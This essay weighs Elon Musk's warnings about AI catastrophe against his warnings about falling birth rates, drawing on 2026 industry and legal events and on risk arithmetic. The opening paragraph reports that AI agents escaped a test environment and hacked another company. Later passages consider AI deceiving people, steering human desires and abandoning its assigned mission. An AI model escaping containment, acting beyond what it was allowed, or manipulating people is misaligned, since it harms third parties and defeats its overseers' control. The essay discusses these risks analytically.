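On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked developers to leave more time between major advances so that safety work could catch up, and he cited a recent case in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk endorsed the essay within hours with a reply that read, in full, "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

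Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic with the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI, but Musk's three words contained no promise. President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Grech wrote that by 17 September neither Musk nor Altman had publicly defended the position they had just taken.

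Even agreeing in public carried some legal risk. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, arguing that statements by the companies' leaders on 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). So Musk could have slowed xAI alone without giving them grounds to sue.

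His AI division has kept expanding instead. It launched a new model, Grok 4.7, on 21 September, nine days after his reply (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). On 4 October Musk said he would rename the division SpaceXSI, adopting Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). In November US regulators authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites to serve as AI data centres (MadRobot, *SpaceX wins US approval to launch 1 million AI data centre satellites*, 2026). That month Musk also reportedly told staff that SpaceX was falling behind in AI (Ehsan, *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, 2026).

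Amodei had asked for a slower pace, not a halt, so releasing one model does not contradict his proposal. But none of these steps looks like restraint, and a company that believes it is behind has the most to lose from slowing down.

The most detailed recent outside assessment of xAI's safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the pause letter. In July 2026 the institute gave xAI an F and ranked it seventh of nine developers, down from fourth the previous winter. Seven experts graded the companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company tested its models for some dangerous abilities but not for the ability to do AI research, and it had no procedure linking a bad result to a decision about release. xAI also got an F for existential safety, the category closest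 to Musk's warnings, as did five other companies, and none of the nine scored above D+.

xAI did not answer the institute's survey, which five of the nine companies completed, so the graders may have missed work that it keeps private. Bias against Musk is a less likely explanation for the grade, given that he once advised the institute and paid for its research. And private work would not excuse the missing release procedure, which a company can publish without giving away anything of commercial value.

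On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop SpaceX's AI division, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's unfair competition law and on warnings by the companies' leaders. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint quotes Altman and Amodei. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) also mentions Musk's 2023 remark to Fox News that AI could bring "civilization destruction", but does not say whether the plaintiffs cite it. The plaintiffs call several practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence, a word Musk had added to his division's name less than six weeks earlier. No court had ruled on the claims by 13 November.

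## Whether the two warnings can be held together

Musk does not contradict himself by fearing two dangers at once. His warnings clash only when he ranks them, or when his answer to one danger seems to make the other worse. There are four ways to reconcile them:

1. Birth rates are the biggest danger only if AI turns out well. Musk set this condition himself in 2019.
2. Population decline has already begun in many countries, while an AI catastrophe may never happen. Musk's defenders can argue this on his behalf. He came closest to it in Riyadh, where he sorted the dangers by date.
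3. AI and robots will make up for the missing people, and AI may even raise the birth rate. Musk has said both.
4. Both warnings serve one aim, the survival and spread of consciousness. Musk describes his companies this way, and in 2024 he tied birth rates to the same aim.

### If AI turns out well

The condition makes the two warnings consistent in the Shanghai debate, where Musk ranked only the dangers other than AI. It doesn't do the same for his tweet of June 2022, in which he called low fertility a bigger risk than AI. If he was assuming that AI would be harmless, any danger would be a bigger risk, so the comparison is meaningful only if AI might go wrong.

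Musk's later forecasts also weaken the condition. In 2019 he placed the population problem 20 years ahead, around 2039. In July 2026 he told The Economist that within ten years robots would help create such abundance that money would become meaningless. If AI goes well, it should arrive before the population problem and relieve most of the harm. Some other danger would then deserve first place, perhaps nuclear war. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Musk named nuclear war as an exception to his forecast of plenty.

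### A trend against a chance

More than half of all countries have fertility below replacement, and a certain loss can be greater than the expected loss from a risk. At the top of Musk's range, a 20 percent chance that AI kills everyone, the expected loss is 20 percent of humanity. If fertility worldwide settled at 1.6 children per woman, the population would eventually shrink by about 0.9 percent a year. It would be 20 percent smaller after about 25 years of decline and 50 percent smaller after about 76, so by a simple head count, decline would eventually be the greater loss.

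That count treats a person who never exists as equal to a person who dies, which many people would reject. It also stops at an arbitrary date. Half of today's population is about four billion, roughly the number alive in the mid-1970s. A population of that size can grow back to eight billion, but extinction is permanent. Since Musk says low birth rates could end civilization, it is fairer to compare how likely each danger is to end it, and how soon.

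| | AI catastrophe | Low fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10 to 20 percent, by Musk's estimate | Already below replacement in most countries, but nobody knows for how long |
| Share of humanity lost | Possibly everyone | Half in about 76 years of decline, at a worldwide rate of 1.6 |
| Time until it threatens the species | Humans lose control in about ten years, by Musk's forecast | About 1,000 years at a rate of 1.6, or 300 at Singapore's 0.87 |
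| Room to correct course | Little or none after humans lose control | Every generation can recover, though each has fewer potential parents |

At a worldwide fertility rate of 1.6, the population would take about 33 generations to fall to one million. Suppose each generation has a one-in-ten chance of bringing fertility back to replacement for good. The chance that this never happens in 33 generations is 0.9 to the power of 33, or about 3 percent, well below Musk's odds for AI. It would be at least 10 percent, his lower figure for AI, only if each generation's chance of recovery were about 7 percent or less.

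If the whole world fell to Singapore's fertility rate, ten generations would be enough, and the same one-in-ten chance of recovery in each generation would leave a 35 percent risk. Low fertility could therefore be a more probable threat than AI, but only if every society stayed at that rate for three centuries.

AI is also the much more urgent danger by Musk's dates. He expects humans to have lost control in ten years, when the world will have more people than it does now, even under the lowest of the main forecasts. If fertility is still low then, people can try to raise it in the following decades.

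The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument from timing in 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*. He called it "100% false" that underpopulation could cause human extinction, though he accepted that ageing would make life unpleasant in some countries. His main argument was that technology would transform the world before 2100, probably through AI and otherwise through genetic engineering for intelligence. He gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that neither would happen. Worrying about underpopulation in 2100, he wrote, was like worrying about underpopulation on Mars. (Musk does worry about the population of Mars.)

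Alexander's argument is harder for Musk to answer than for most people. A demographer who doubts that AI will change much can consistently worry about 2100. Musk expects machines to be in charge by about 2036, so he has to explain why a trend that takes centuries should take priority. Alexander relied on forecasts that the population would keep growing for about 80 more years. Newer forecasts put the peak earlier, but that makes little difference if AI transforms the world in the 2030s.

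AI progress could stall, however. It had shown no sign of that by late 2026, but Musk's dates have slipped. In October 2024 he thought AI might be able to do anything a human can within a year or two. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he again gave a timeline of a year or two, this time for AI smarter than any human. Robots are further behind. Tesla has repeatedly missed its production schedule for Optimus, its humanoid robot, and Musk has warned that manufacturing will be "agonizingly slow" at first (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*). A society that waited for machines and did not get them would have fewer potential mothers when it tried to recover, so even Alexander's 5 to 10 percent justifies some insurance.

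Ageing also does harm long before extinction. The labour economist David Autor argued that rich countries will run out of workers before they run out of jobs, unless they massively change their immigration policies. As Ivanova reported, he called this a demographic fact, because everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 is already alive. Immigration aside, he is right about the supply of workers, but the demand for them is less certain. Autor treated AI as a tool that makes workers more capable, like a chainsaw or a calculator, while Musk expects it to replace them.

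Musk also doesn't usually have to choose between addressing the two dangers. Telling people to have three children doesn't hinder the engineers who test Grok. This is a good defence of giving both warnings, but not a reason to put birth rates above AI.

### Robots, AI and the birth rate

In Davos, Musk said there are too few young people to look after the old and that a robot could care for an elderly parent. He predicted that robots would outnumber people and that, if all went well, people would run out of things to ask them for. Two weeks later he applied the same reasoning to national power, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the United States has a quarter of China's population and has had fertility below replacement since about 1971, so it "can't win on the human front" but might have a chance with robots.

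Musk thinks this remedy depends on robots far more than on chatbots. In October 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that language models alone could raise world output by only 20 to 30 percent, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu.

He has also predicted that AI will increase the birth rate, even though he expects it to "one-shot the human limbic system", apparently meaning that it will overwhelm the part of the brain behind emotion and desire. He made the prediction in a post that TelecomLive's *Elon Musk’s bizarre prediction for future* dates to 21 August 2025. He added, "Also, we’re gonna program it that way", but did not explain how. Futurism found the post contradictory, since adults and minors were already forming romantic attachments to chatbots. Such attachments give people less reason to look for a partner.

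Musk's Davos remarks suggest a more plausible mechanism. He imagined robots watching children, which would save parents time, and abundance would save them money. Parents would then give up less to have a third child. But some of the world's lowest birth rates are in rich countries such as Singapore and South Korea. Payments to parents may only bring forward births that would have happened anyway, and cheaper childcare might do no better.

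Programming AI to raise the birth rate also has a drawback that Musk did not mention. An AI that could change how many children people want could probably change what else they want. Its makers, or the AI itself, would steer one of the most personal decisions people make, which is a mild version of the loss of control he warns about. When Patel raised the danger of AI deceiving people, Musk replied that humans already fool each other all the time.

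A year after that post, Musk was still writing that humans were disappearing, so he evidently did not think AI had solved the problem. AsiaOne reported that one commenter who largely agreed with him asked whether he was adding to the problem by building robots at scale.

If the robots arrive and do what people want, the old would no longer depend on a shrinking number of workers. The stagnation in Jones's model would also disappear, because knowledge levels off there only when the number of researchers shrinks. If machines keep the total research effort constant, knowledge keeps growing however few people there are, though more and more slowly if ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the original rate would then take an ever larger research effort. Alexander thought that population decline would matter little for innovation even without AI. He guessed that over a century science would slow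 to 10 percent of its present pace if the number of researchers stayed the same, and to 7 percent if the population fell by 30 percent. He admitted that his numbers were probably far off.

Even if robots produced abundance, fewer people would exist to enjoy it, and small cultures and languages would still die out. Robots cannot replenish the human species, so it could still go extinct if fertility never recovers. Anyone who values human lives and cultures for their own sake should count these as serious losses, and Musk does. But they would happen slowly, and they differ from his 2021 warning of a "crumbling" civilization, in which society itself breaks down.

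Alexander also saw a conflict between fearing a shortage of labour and fearing mass unemployment from technology, and wrote that people have to choose. Musk predicts both: he says that AI will take all the jobs and that there are too few young people to care for the old. Both can come true if the shortage comes in the next few years and the surplus later. In that case the shortage is temporary, and by Musk's forecast it lasts about a decade.

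Robots can remedy population ageing only if AI goes well. If AI kills people or ignores their wishes, that remedy is lost, so someone who counts on robots to solve the population problem has an extra reason to worry about AI first.

### Whether ageing is a reason not to pause

If ageing countries need robots, delaying AI would hurt them. Musk made a similar point about government debt in the Patel interview. He said the United States would go bankrupt and "fail as a country" without AI and robots, and that it needed enough time to build them before that happened (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*). By July 2026, he also thought people should probably not press a stop button for AI if they had one.

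His reasoning is a fairly good argument against a permanent stop, which would leave ageing countries to manage with human carers and the technology they already had, but a poor one against the pause of at least six months proposed in the letter he signed in 2023. Countries whose populations have already peaked are shrinking by about half a percent a year, so they lose about a quarter of a percent of their people in six months. The US government pays about $1 trillion a year in interest on a debt of $38.5 trillion, by Ma's figures, so half a year's interest adds about 1.3 percent to the debt.

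Half a year without help is a real loss to an 85-year-old who needs it. But if a pause lowered the chance of human extinction by just one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Nobody knows whether it would, since developers might waste the six months, or less careful ones might ignore the pause and catch up. Those objections are serious, but they have nothing to do with birth rates. Ageing would be a good argument against a pause only if the pause were extended for decades.

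### Consciousness as the common aim

Musk thinks that humans may be the only conscious beings in the universe. In Davos he compared consciousness to a tiny candle that could easily go out in a vast darkness, and said that SpaceX exists to carry it beyond Earth. At the Milken event in May 2024, he argued from the same belief that humanity's position was so precarious that everyone listening should have at least three children. Hetzner also reported Musk's view that a natural or self-inflicted disaster will eventually destroy any civilization confined to one planet.

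By July 2026 Musk was saying that his real aim had always been to carry human consciousness into the far future, that Mars was just a vehicle for it, and that AI was now a very important part of the plan, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026).

The historian Rebecca Charbonneau rejects this way of thinking. Rogelberg quotes her argument that technology leaders see the future as a race against catastrophe and use that view to justify building more technology "at any cost". Musk does tend to answer each danger with something his companies make: robots for ageing, rockets for disasters on Earth, and Grok for dangerous AI. The dangers can still be real despite his commercial interest, but an aim as broad as preserving consciousness can justify almost any project and does not establish which danger he should deal with first.

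Whether the two warnings can be held together depends on whether conscious minds that run on computers count as much as human ones. Patel came close to this question when he asked why the risk from AI would not follow settlers to Mars, since Grok would be on the ship. Musk answered that he was not sure AI was the main risk he worried about, and that consciousness was what mattered. He wanted to maximize the "light cone of consciousness and intelligence". (A light cone is the part of space and time that anything starting from here could reach.) He expected humans to end up with less than 1 percent of all intelligence. When Patel concluded that AIs on Mars could carry on even if something happened to the humans, Musk said that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to come along.

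If digital minds count fully, low human birth rates hardly matter to the total number of minds, because computers could run enormous numbers of copies. The warning about AI also loses some of its force. It would be a terrible crime for an AI to kill every human, but consciousness could survive in digital minds. The worst outcome would then be that machines that are intelligent but not conscious fill the galaxy, with no one there to experience it. Musk told Patel that consciousness is more debatable than intelligence, yet he often speaks of spreading the two together.

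If only human minds count, both dangers are serious, but AI comes first on Musk's own forecasts because it could kill everyone within decades, while low fertility would take centuries to do so. Someone who holds this view would put birth rates first only if they were also confident that AI would be safe, which is the condition Musk set in Shanghai.

Musk's latest remarks favour human minds. In a podcast that the magazine *Tablet* released on 1 December 2026, he spoke of maximizing the light cone of human consciousness. According to Huxiu, he expected machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence millions of times over but said he was still on the human side. Larry Page had called him a speciesist for the same preference.

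Even an AI that wanted to preserve human consciousness might not want many humans. When Patel compared humanity's future to that of chimpanzees, Musk pointed out that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. He said he would tell Grok to expand human consciousness but admitted that it might not stick to that mission. An AI that kept people only because they were interesting could keep far fewer than eight billion of them, and the human population would then collapse even though consciousness survived.
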